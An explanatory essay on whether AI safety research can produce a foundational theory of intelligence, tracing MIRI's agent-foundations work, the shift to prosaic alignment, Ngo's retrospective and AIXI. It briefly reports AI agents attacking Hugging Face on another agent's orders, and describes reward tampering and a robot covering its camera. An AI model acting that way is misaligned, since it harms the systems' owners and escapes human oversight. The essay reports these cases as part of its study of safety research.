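# Can AI safety research yield a foundational understanding of intelligence?

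## What is a foundational understanding of intelligence, and why did safety researchers want one?

A foundational understanding of intelligence would be a general theory that explains why systems are intelligent and predicts how they behave, including systems that nobody has studied yet. Nobody has such a theory. Engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) without one by training neural networks, which are programs that learn the values of millions or even trillions of adjustable numbers from data, and then measuring how well the trained networks perform. AI safety research tries to keep such systems from doing harm. Part of the field began as an attempt to develop the missing theory, because the researchers involved thought that people could not make a mind safe unless they understood it.

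Good performance does not guarantee understanding, even in small cases. An image classifier can do well on a standard test and still miss a cow on a beach. Timothy Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a well-known study in which classifiers recognised cows much more readily against grass. The networks had partly learned to detect pasture, and if the test photographs also show cows in fields, this problem won't show up in the score. Engineers can predict some things, such as a network's final error. Scaling laws relate that error to the network's size, its data and the computing power used to train it. These laws hold across many orders of magnitude, so a company can estimate the error of a huge network before paying to train it. But Nguyen finds no robust general account of which inputs are unfamiliar enough to make a trained network unreliable.

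The gap matters more once a system acts on its own. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and their goal came from another AI agent, not a human. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned in words. Such transcripts help explain an incident afterwards, but they are a poor substitute for knowing beforehand what a system will do. Newer models can also increasingly reason without writing anything down.

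### Intelligence, agents, alignment

Intelligence is the hardest of the basic words to define. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a 1956 workshop, but he did not define intelligence. The proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Nguyen points to a later collection of 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and doubts that anyone will merge them into one. He settles for a list of features that come in degrees, including learning, planning, abstraction and efficiency under limited resources. He treats formal measures of intelligence as idealisations, not as the agreed core of a science. Without an agreed definition, two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

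Safety researchers often avoid this dispute by talking about agents. An agent is a system that uses beliefs about its environment to choose actions that pursue its goals. Both goals and beliefs matter for safety. In Levine's example, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, and a drone delivering a pizza will still set it down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway.

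Agency also comes in degrees. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater responds to a drop in temperature by cooling the room further. It keeps a room warm only while the equipment around it stays as installed. A system that kept succeeding after such rewirings would need a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict the results of actions.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of reasoning on it, as economists hoped to do by reasoning from individual preferences to markets and then from markets to inflation. An imprecise theory is like a good analogy, which helps with the immediate problem but can't support further levels of reasoning.

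### Three things a theory could be

A theory of ideal reasoning describes how an agent ought to form beliefs and make choices, usually with no limit on its computing power. It would give safety researchers a standard of correctness to apply before running a system. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation where most of this research began, gives the example of probability theory in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). Someone who knows the theory can inspect a learning system's priors, the probabilities it starts with, and look for hypotheses with a prior of exactly zero. The system can never learn those hypotheses, whatever evidence it receives, and a tester could run it for years without establishing this.

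A theory of training would describe what results from applying a learning procedure to a neural network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory, called "learning mechanics", is emerging, with falsifiable quantitative predictions about the course of training and the resulting network. A theory of training could let safety researchers reject a training plan without first building the dangerous system. That would take much more than learning mechanics now aims for, since its predictions mostly concern coarse aggregate statistics. Levine would like a theory that predicts from the training process which goals a system will in effect pursue.

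Some safety researchers also hope for an account of what all capable minds share, whatever their design. It would cover systems that can't be tested, either because nobody has built them yet or because their makers let nobody inspect them. Levine describes theorems of this kind by Richens, Everitt and Abel, which show that if an agent performs well across a wide enough range of conditions or goals, its behaviour must reveal a model of its environment. The first theorem does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents that model internally.

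These theories differ in how much they have to cover, and Rice and Manheim express this difference in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system x will act. A researcher who wants to build one safe system from scratch needs only ∃x P(x), which means that P holds for at least one system. A researcher who has to vet whatever a company builds needs ∀x P(x), which means that P holds for every system, including those whose internal reasoning nobody can follow. A theory of ideal reasoning might establish the first and still fall far short of the second. A theory of training would fall in between, since it would cover all systems that engineers build with one family of methods, but no others.

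### What a foundational result looks like

Researchers in this tradition most envy computability theory. In the 1930s Alan Turing defined an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules, and showed that a single machine of this kind, given suitable instructions, can simulate all the others. The theory also establishes limits on what programs can do. Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program will ever stop on a given input. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. If H answers "stops", D loops forever, and if H answers "loops", D stops. When D runs on its own text, either answer from H is wrong, so H cannot exist. This holds for every computer built since, and nobody had to test one to establish it. Soares cites Turing and Alonzo Church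 because they worked out in principle how to solve problems that no machine of their day could solve, and the theory was ready when computers arrived.

Expected utility theory lies closer to the subject, because it concerns choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent with preferences among lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. They assumed four things. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). Its preferences never run in a circle (transitivity). Small changes in probability never abruptly reverse a preference (continuity). And if someone mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the agent's preference between them stays as it was (independence). It follows that there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome ω, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly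 when

$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

The agent behaves as if it were maximising the average value of u. The proof applies equally to a person, a firm or a program. People usually accept the axioms because agents that break them lose out. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with and less money.

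The classical picture assumes an agent that can update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of possible futures, which Levine calls a serious drawback. Computability theory applies to every real computer, but no real agent has the computing power that the classical picture assumes. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, a 2015 essay on MIRI's site, cites a closely related flaw as a reason for the whole programme: the existing tools for describing rational agents assume that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the best theories do not fit the best practical designs.

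### The argument for deconfusion

MIRI used the name "agent foundations" for its field of mathematical and philosophical research into what agents, goals, beliefs and rational choice are. The research was meant to achieve deconfusion, which means finding concepts clear enough to state a problem precisely before anyone looks for a solution. Nate Soares's *2018 Update* informally defines deconfusion as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and gives infinity as an example. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. A student today can avoid that confusion without being cleverer than they were, because later mathematicians found better concepts and passed them on.

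The argument for seeking a foundational understanding of intelligence begins with the claim that people can build powerful AI without clear concepts. Soares cites evolution as a precedent. This blind process selected genomes for reproductive success and produced human brains, which humans went on to use for video games and birth control. Similarly, engineers could train a system to perform well at one thing and get a system that pursues something merely correlated with it.

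Soares thought testing could not reliably catch the difference, and gave an example from circuit design. In 2002 two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a genetic program, a search that mutates and recombines candidate designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. One solution did without the capacitors that a human designer would rely on. Instead, it used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Had the researchers tested on a simulated board with every feature they considered relevant, the simulation would have left out radio reception, and they would never have seen this way to fail. The example shows that a test depends on the assumptions of the person who wrote it. It is also slight evidence in favor of testing, since the researchers found the trick by looking at a real circuit, not by having a theory of search.

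Soares concludes that people need unusually high confidence in a machine smarter than its makers before they switch it on, and that trial and error cannot provide it. Readers disputed this premise at once. Under the copy of *MIRI's Approach* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked why researchers could not test for safety much earlier, on a population of a hundred childlike AIs, and propagate the safest designs as the population grew more intelligent. Prosaic alignment, which tries to align AI built with known methods, relies on a similar hope that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Whether they do is still one of the main points of disagreement.

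If Soares is right that a theory is needed, researchers still have to find out which theory is missing. His method was to ask what they would be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. For example, they might have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and a single goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They would still have to work out what program the computer should run.

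Researchers know how to solve a related problem by brute force, in which a program maximizes the score given by a device inside an indestructible box. The program treats every possible Turing machine up to some size as a hypothesis about the box, discards those that conflict with its observations, weights the rest by simplicity, and takes the actions they predict will score highest. If the box were not indestructible, the best-scoring plan would probably be to break it open and tamper with the score. Diamond comes with no such score, so the program would have to look inside its hypotheses and count the carbon. But each hypothesis is an opaque program that yields only predicted observations, and no part of it is labelled "carbon". Even with a label, the goal would still have to make sense after the program discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

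This is the most persuasive step in the argument, because it distinguishes a lack of ideas from a lack of computing power. One reader of the 2015 essay replied that programmers make computers carry out tasks by fixed methods all the time, and that Google Maps does not hack construction machinery to build a shorter route. The reply counts against the idea that useful AI must be an open-ended maximiser, but it leaves unsolved the problem of how to write the diamond program.

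Soares then kept only the problems that mathematicians could work on productively now, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve anyway, and that nobody could safely hand over to a machine. These problems looked remote from engineering, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) to explain why. It takes place in a world with aeroplanes but without calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, a researcher, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there. Her institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso, the sceptic, objects that nobody is going to fire rockets out of cannons. Beth agrees, but replies that anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She also thinks that simple problems let people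 prove each other wrong, whereas someone with an elaborate flowchart of gears and rudders can answer any objection by saying that his rocket won't do that.

The dialogue makes the position clear, but it cannot show that AI resembles rocketry, because its readers already know that calculus exists and was the right thing to look for. According to the 2015 essay, researchers without that knowledge might have studied aether instead of gravitation, with no way of telling in advance which was fruitless. A critic in the comments compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers working on the safety of the Saturn V using what they knew about fire arrows. The reply was that Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity would be a closer comparison, but this is fair only if there is something like calculus to discover about intelligence.

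To support this method, Soares notes that Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, 46 years before Deep Blue, and that Andrey Kolmogorov put probability on firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. Because these successes were picked with hindsight, they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it does. Soares also relies on a premise he himself calls controversial, that solutions to his simplified problems would help with future AI regardless of its architecture. Critics have since disputed whether intelligence has a simple theory and whether anyone could finish one in time.

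Rice and Manheim found that supporters of MIRI's research, which the organisation has since moved away from, had been making four different cases for it. The mildest is that the work has some incidental value, such as helping people understand how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI fail. The other three are that it will clear up the confusion about agency, that it will let people specify at least one safe system precisely, and that it will let them predict any system. Each of these three also includes the claim that aligning smarter-than-human AI is impossible without this research. The analogies and the history support the view that theory helps, but they fall well short of showing that it is necessary. Someone who accepts only the mildest case can put their effort elsewhere if the research stalls, but someone who accepts any of the others would have to conclude that nobody should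 build smarter-than-human AI until the research succeeds.

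## Has the field moved away from that aim, and why?

MIRI came close to that conclusion. In January 2024 it announced that its top priority was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, followed by public communication and then technical research. Its leaders still thought that people needed to understand intelligence far better before building such a machine, but they no longer expected researchers to reach that understanding in time unless governments gave them extra years. Later in 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team.

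The organisation that began the search for a foundational understanding of intelligence has stopped, and most safety researchers now study the kinds of AI that companies already build. The field grew many times over, mostly with people who came to do other work, and the theorists became a small part of it. Few of today's researchers gave up an earlier interest in foundations.

### The record, 2013 to 2024

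MIRI began to focus on mathematics in 2013. Until that January it was called the Singularity Institute, and it had put much of its effort into conferences and arguing that advanced AI was dangerous. Now it invited mathematicians to workshops on how an idealised agent could reason about itself. In one early paper, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues showed how a formal language could assign probabilities to statements about its own truth. By the end of 2014, MIRI had written an agenda of such problems.

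In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave newcomers other problems to work on. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and Christiano was a co-author. The paper took ordinary machine learning as given and described ways it could go wrong. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases, or cover its camera so that it could no longer see any mess. People could study such failures with existing tools, and the paper suggested experiments.

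Christiano named and defended this way of working. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, reconstructs the argument in *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on the field. Christiano called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can do, prosaic if engineers could build it in a way "which doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". He argued that if engineers were going to reach AGI by scaling up familiar methods, safety researchers could start on those methods at once. He disagreed with people who thought useful safety work had to wait until researchers knew more about what powerful AI would look like, and with those, especially at MIRI, who thought nobody could align prosaic AGI at all.

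MIRI did not accept this, but in 2017 it went beyond its old mathematics, beginning a new programme and hiring engineers for it. Soares's 2018 update described a search for new foundations for machine intelligence, as an alternative to neural networks, with workings that people could follow from the start. MIRI had changed its method, but its aim was if anything more ambitious than before. It also stopped publishing most of its results by default, because it worried that they would help others build more powerful AI.

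At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the organisation's main effort. Because most of the work was private, outsiders can't judge whether the ideas were wrong or just slow to develop, and later theorists can't learn much from the failure. The smaller agent foundations team kept working at MIRI until 2024. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (February 2026), Ngo wrote that the team's former members were still doing a lot of great thinking.

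### How much theory is left?

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, accepted 300 as a plausible but generous estimate of the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers. It compared this with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, 30,000 of whom had attended a single conference in 2021. At OpenAI, about seven of roughly 400 people worked on the team for aligning very capable systems. These figures cover all technical safety work, including experiments on existing models, so the number of people looking for a theory of intelligence must have been much smaller than 300.

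Grants give a better idea of how theory fared against the alternatives. Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest funder, made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, for $500,000. By Ngo's account, it gave about ten times as much at around the same time to a centre at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million. MIRI's grant was seven and a half times as large as the year before but only about 9% of the 2017 total, so agent foundations remained a small part of the field. These figures are an imperfect measure of funding for theory, because some university groups did theoretical work and MIRI was by then spending heavily on engineers.

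More recently, other funders have begun to support theory. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private sources. Its call for proposals included complexity theory, game theory and learning theory alongside experimental work. Even if only a fifth of that money went to theory, it would about equal Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which studies agents composed of other agents, has received around $2 million. It began to grow reasonably fast in 2026, after struggling for several years to raise money and keep staff. Christiano has also gone back to theory, and now looks for mathematical ways to explain what a trained network does.

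Much of this work has a narrower aim than MIRI's had. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who joined the AI Security Institute, studies debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Complexity theory can help establish when an honest debater should win. Such a result would help people supervise systems more capable than they are, but it would not explain the debaters' intelligence. Mathematical work on AI safety as a whole has grown, but at most a few dozen people are attempting a general theory of agents.

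The division is not always clean. In a comment on the opening post of Ngo's series, one reader said that real progress seemed to be coming from computational mechanics, singular learning theory, multi-agent game theory, and the use of causal diagrams to define an agent. Ngo replied that nobody had promoted any of this as prosaic alignment, and that he would classify at least the last two as agent foundations. By his definition, the agent foundations programme has spread beyond MIRI and its former staff, but a definition that can be widened to include whatever is going well also makes it easier to call the programme healthy.

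### Ngo's retrospective

Ngo's history of the field is the fullest attempt so far to explain the change, but he is not a neutral historian. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety. He started working on it about two years before writing the history, and he acknowledges that readers could see him as promoting his own work.

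Ngo thinks science advances when people develop new concepts that fit together and eventually replace an older way of describing the world. He thinks the early alignment community was unusually good at developing such concepts. For example, it proposed that a trained system might have goals of its own, distinct from the objective its makers trained it on. This now seems so obvious that people forget someone had to think of it. Ngo believes most alignment researchers no longer try to make this kind of progress. A senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him that the best way to see whether they were making progress was to use Claude, the company's AI model, and see how aligned it was. Ngo thinks agent foundations is the only part of the field that consistently aims at deeper concepts, with some interpretability work as a partial exception.

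Ngo cares about this because of how far scientific theories generalise. Alignment researchers hope to predictably influence a transition unlike anything in history. Newton's laws held for planets nobody had seen, so someone with a theory of that quality could reasonably hope to say something about AI that nobody has built. A researcher who improves the behaviour of this year's model has much weaker grounds for expecting the improvement to carry over. Ngo concludes that such work will affect the world mostly through unplanned side effects.

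*What just happened?* is about those side effects. Its main charge is that safety researchers, in the name of alignment, did much of the work that made AI more powerful. This work began around 2018, when Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a method of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI whose work they cannot check directly. They and their colleagues then mostly built reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI used RLHF in InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. Another OpenAI team, which included several alignment researchers, trained a model to look things up online, partly in the hope that this would make it more honest. A member of that team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as the same system without the web.

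Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little, and that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. Ngo responds by citing OpenAI's finding that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a 175-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation. The AI evaluator Beth Barnes replied that this probably exaggerates the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please those same raters. But that bias probably doesn't account for the whole result, since the imitation-trained model was more than a hundred times larger. The finding supports the claim that safety research made language models into better products, though it can't establish how much sooner those products arrived.

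Ngo tells similar stories about DeepMind and Anthropic. When Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, he persuaded colleagues to take large language models seriously, helped start DeepMind's first one in 2020 and then led the work on tuning a model with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly, since researchers could then try to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic was building the very technology whose dangers it proposed to study.

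Ngo attributes the pattern partly to a change in how researchers justified their work. MIRI had chosen its simplified problems without promising that they would lead directly to applications. As effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, became more influential, researchers increasingly had to say what good consequences a project would have. Ngo thinks this standard is easy to abuse, because the future could go so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the project they already wanted to do helps. For example, people defended speeding up one ingredient of AI after another by arguing that rapid progress now would prevent an even more sudden jump later. He also says that almost everyone, including himself, was unwilling to criticise powerful colleagues in public.

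Ngo also argues that Christiano made a conceptual mistake by treating prosaic alignment as opposed to understanding intelligence. This may be the retrospective's most important point for the future of foundational research. MIRI, on the opposing side, made much the same assumption, since both saw a theory of intelligence mainly as a tool for building a safe AI from scratch. But how people build an AI and how they align it are separate matters. Engineers could build an AGI out of neural networks without understanding it, and others could use a theory of intelligence to align it. Ngo now hopes agent foundations will help align AI in this way. He suspects that Christiano overlooked the possibility because he imagined building and aligning as consecutive steps, when in practice researchers apply alignment techniques throughout training. The name "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion,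 because it was supposed to mean the alignment of prosaic AI but people could just as easily read it as a prosaic way of aligning AI.

The logical point seems right, but it is less certain that Christiano made the mistake. Ngo's main evidence is a passage in which Christiano reports, as an objection to his own proposal, the view of some MIRI researchers that the most likely route to aligned AI is to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Christiano could describe their plan that way without believing that the understanding would be useless for any other plan, and Ngo offers his reading as a guess. It is also much easier to say that a theory could help align a neural network than to show how. An engineer learns little from a theorem about an agent with explicit beliefs and preferences until someone can find those beliefs and preferences in a network with a trillion parameters. Ngo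 has shown that the success of prosaic methods in building AI does not settle whether a theory is needed.

He wants to stop promoting "alignment research" as a category because the label now covers too much work that speeds up AI. He would support research that aims at a deep scientific understanding and is done by people with integrity. He objects to a community that keeps producing the opposite of what it promised having so much influence over what happens next, though he does not claim to know that faster progress in AI has been bad for the world. After readers produced contrary evidence, he withdrew an accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the 2020 paper on scaling laws.

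### What his critics replied

Wei Dai, who has written about AI and decision theory on LessWrong since its early days, thought Ngo had been much too kind to MIRI. He pointed out that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team that might have included a single philosopher. A funder that gave MIRI more in 2016 would have been paying for that plan. Dai blamed the community's bad decisions less on outside pressure than on how bad people in general are at strategy and philosophy, and gave MIRI as an example.

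Ngo asked how Dai knew that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated its intentions around 2013 and hadn't clearly retracted them until much later, and that a researcher employed there from 2015 to 2017 had told him MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI had largely given up the idea of an AI that would carry out humanity's wishes in general, and wanted one that could perform a limited but decisive task. Ngo defended the plan on the grounds that it would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and a team that got stuck there would do far less damage than one that spent heavily on computing power for systems it didn't understand.

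This is a fair defence of the order in which MIRI meant to do things, and MIRI did get stuck without building an AGI. But Dai's evidence shows that at least some of the people who originally wanted a theory of intelligence wanted it as a blueprint, so it is less surprising that MIRI changed methods as soon as it thought it saw a faster way to get one.

Other readers defended the turn to experiments. One thought events had resoundingly vindicated Amodei and Christiano's outlook, even if it was probably flawed in subtle ways. Ngo agreed that their forecast was good. AI has come much closer to AGI without any fundamentally new discovery about intelligence, and progress has been more gradual than Yudkowsky expected, as Christiano predicted. But Ngo didn't think that a good forecast of how companies would build AI vindicated a plan for making it safe. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face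 gave his objection some support.

A researcher who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team objected to Ngo's idea of science because limiting which questions people may ask, to avoid advancing AI capabilities, seemed antithetical to real scientific progress. The objection has merit, since a good theory of intelligence would probably also help people build more capable AI. Ngo admits that he has not yet properly explained why he expects conceptual work to help alignment more than it helps capabilities.

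Someone else suggested that the whole history may have a different explanation: AI was always much easier to make powerful than to align, and drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, the result might have been no better even if the community had behaved better. Ngo's account assumes there was a realistic alternative, but he has more evidence that people reasoned badly than that such an alternative existed.

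### Why the balance shifted

The simplest explanation is that deep learning succeeded without a theory of intelligence. In 2013 it was reasonable to think that nobody would build a capable general system until someone understood thinking much better. Within a decade engineers had built systems that could hold a conversation and write programs, and safety researchers could run experiments on them. For some people, the behaviour of these models has weakened the case for any speculative work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety research job because he saw "no point" in doing more of it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But both men changed their minds years after funding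 and new researchers had moved away from foundational work, so their reassurance can't have caused the original shift.

The history of engineering gives this explanation some support. One of Ngo's readers noted that working steam engines preceded thermodynamics by more than a century and gave scientists something to measure. Another corrected this history, pointing out that James Watt's improved engine relied on his friend Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat. Both accounts suggest that a theory of intelligence might have to develop alongside the machines, though neither implies that people could have done without theory in the end.

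In a December 2024 postmortem for the field, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth blamed researchers' choice of problems. He compared them to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He thinks most of the field works on problems where progress is easy, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people who attempt the hard parts of alignment tend to have little to show for it and get discouraged or move to something more tractable.
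Researchers with easier problems publish results, attract students and come to define the field.

This explanation fits the timing well. *Concrete Problems* gave people tasks on which they could make visible progress, and the field grew fastest around such tasks. The explanation's weakness is that it can account for almost any research Wentworth considers unimportant. An easy problem can still matter, and identifying the real bottlenecks would require much of the understanding that the field lacks.

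Theorists also tend to choose problems that are easy to work on. Ngo complains that for years nearly all theory of reinforcement learning dealt with problems small enough to write out in a table, because theorems about them were easier to prove. Rif A. Saurous, a graduate student at MIT from 1997 to 2002, recalls that his laboratory more or less dismissed neural networks. Its members couldn't reproduce Yann LeCun's results, and they preferred methods that were easy to train and had a better theory. They were wrong about which methods had a future, so a field with more theorists might have spent the extra years proving things about the wrong systems.

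Funders strengthened the preference for tractable work. One reason Open Philanthropy's staff gave for keeping MIRI's grants modest was that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that most of those researchers did not yet take AGI seriously, so the funder was deferring to people who had missed the problem. His essay on the two ontologies, or sets of basic concepts a field uses to describe its subject, discusses what was lost in winning them over. In machine learning, for example, designers gave an agent its goal by writing a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour. Telling an AI what to do in English hardly made sense in those terms, though language models have since made it ordinary.

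Ngo thinks that safety researchers wasted time translating their ideas into the language of deep learning, and sometimes confused themselves by doing so. For example, they adopted the term "goal misgeneralisation" for a system that learns the wrong goal from its training. The term implies that there was a correct way to generalise from the examples, but Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that nobody has defined correct generalisation. He now values his own attempt to explain alignment in deep learning terms much less than he once did, and he thinks Open Philanthropy and others made a significant mistake by pushing for this kind of engagement. He allows that machine learning researchers made their colleagues more precise, and that at least one translation helped by leading to interesting experiments on what models can infer from scattered training data.

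Ngo's examples are well chosen, but he picked them himself and in hindsight. In the comments on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, one reader doubted that a difference in basic concepts explained the disputes between Anthropic's safety staff and outside researchers. The reader argued that if any disagreement about what alignment means counts as a clash of ontologies, the idea covers every disagreement in the field. Another reply to Ngo pointed out that new concepts rarely displace old ones before an experiment favours them, and that most of the striking experiments on AI goals came after 2024. A funder in 2016 had much less evidence than Ngo has now.

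Pressure from funders explains the composition of the field better than it explains what happened at MIRI. Open Philanthropy's largest early grant to MIRI came in the year MIRI moved its main effort to engineering. MIRI chose that programme itself, and its leaders judged that the programme had failed. Funding probably mattered more to people who might have started new theory groups. Jan Kulveit, of the Prague group, recalls that in early 2023 he and his colleagues discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning. They published none of these ideas and continued working on their theory of agents. He thinks the opposite choice would have made them richer and better known, and that they got almost no credit for the one they made.

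Earlier estimates of when AGI will arrive, known as shorter timelines, also pushed people away from slow research. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, describes the attitude in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel that there is no time to stand around writing, let alone to develop a branch of mathematics. MIRI's 2024 announcement shows the same reasoning in people who believed in the mathematics. But researchers have acted on such forecasts before and been wrong about the dates. Ngo remembers Leike arguing at DeepMind in 2019 that AGI was about six years away. He credits Leike with expecting much faster progress than almost anyone else did, but notes that the literal prediction failed. Six years would have been long enough to complete a doctorate in agent foundations.

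The remaining possibility is that theory produced too little. An early contributor to MIRI's mathematics commented on Ngo's post that agent foundations has little connection with the AI that companies are building, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Another reader thought intelligence was too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo believes that several of the early results are deep, and reports that a professor of logic told him the 2013 paper on truth and probability belongs in every logic textbook. But he concedes that nobody has yet built on most of these results in a way that makes their depth obvious.

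A handful of people working for a decade is a weak test of whether a theory of intelligence is possible, so the shortage of results is better evidence about the methods they tried than about the goal. The shortage is more useful for explaining why they stopped. Soares and Yudkowsky were more committed to the search than any funder and had no need to impress machine learning conferences, but by 2020 they too had lost confidence in their main line of research.

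## What did the mathematics of ideal agents establish?

An ideal agent is a mathematical model of perfect reasoning and choice, usually with unlimited computing power. Marcus Hutter described one, AIXI, in 2000. He and his student Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, then developed a measure of intelligence to go with it. When MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, much of the early research was about working out what was wrong with AIXI.

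### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter had compiled the 70-odd definitions of intelligence that Nguyen doubts anyone will merge. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they tried to merge them anyway. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The policy π represents the agent as a rule that picks each action based on everything that has happened so far. The sum runs over every computable environment μ (one that a program could simulate) whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so an environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much.

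Suppose there were only three worlds, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A does very well in the simplest world and poorly in the other two, while agent B does the opposite.

| | Simplest world | Middle world | Most complex world | Score | Score with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4875 | 0.7125 |

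Agent A scores higher, with 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525. If we reverse the weights, B scores far higher than A, though neither agent has changed.

The weights in Legg and Hutter's sum depend on program length, which depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language or, in the theory, of universal Turing machine. Mathematicians can usually ignore this choice, because a program for one machine will run on another if we add an interpreter of fixed length, so the two measures of complexity never differ by more than a constant. In this sum, however, the constant is in an exponent. A 20-bit interpreter can change a world's weight by a factor of about a million, so changing the machine can change how the same agents rank.

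Legg and Hutter justified the preference for simple worlds by appealing to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this. The justification does look weak, because Occam's razor concerns which explanation to believe. Someone can follow it and still care most about how an agent performs in complicated worlds, such as ours. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter concede "a few weaknesses" but maintain that the measure captures the essentials.

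### AIXI and its bad priors

AIXI is the agent that gets the highest possible score on this measure. It works like Soares's brute-force program for the indestructible box, which weighted its hypotheses by simplicity, except that AIXI puts no limit on the size of its hypotheses.

No computer can run AIXI. To use a program as a hypothesis, AIXI needs the program's output, but some programs run forever without producing any. Identifying those programs would mean solving the halting problem, which no program can do. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. But even with a length limit of 100 bits, AIXItl would have to consider about 10³⁰ programs.

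AIXI cannot be computed, but it might still serve as a standard if it really is ideal. However, a bad choice of starting weights can prevent it from ever learning, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts. This disproved researchers' conjecture that AIXI would eventually learn to act optimally in any computable world.

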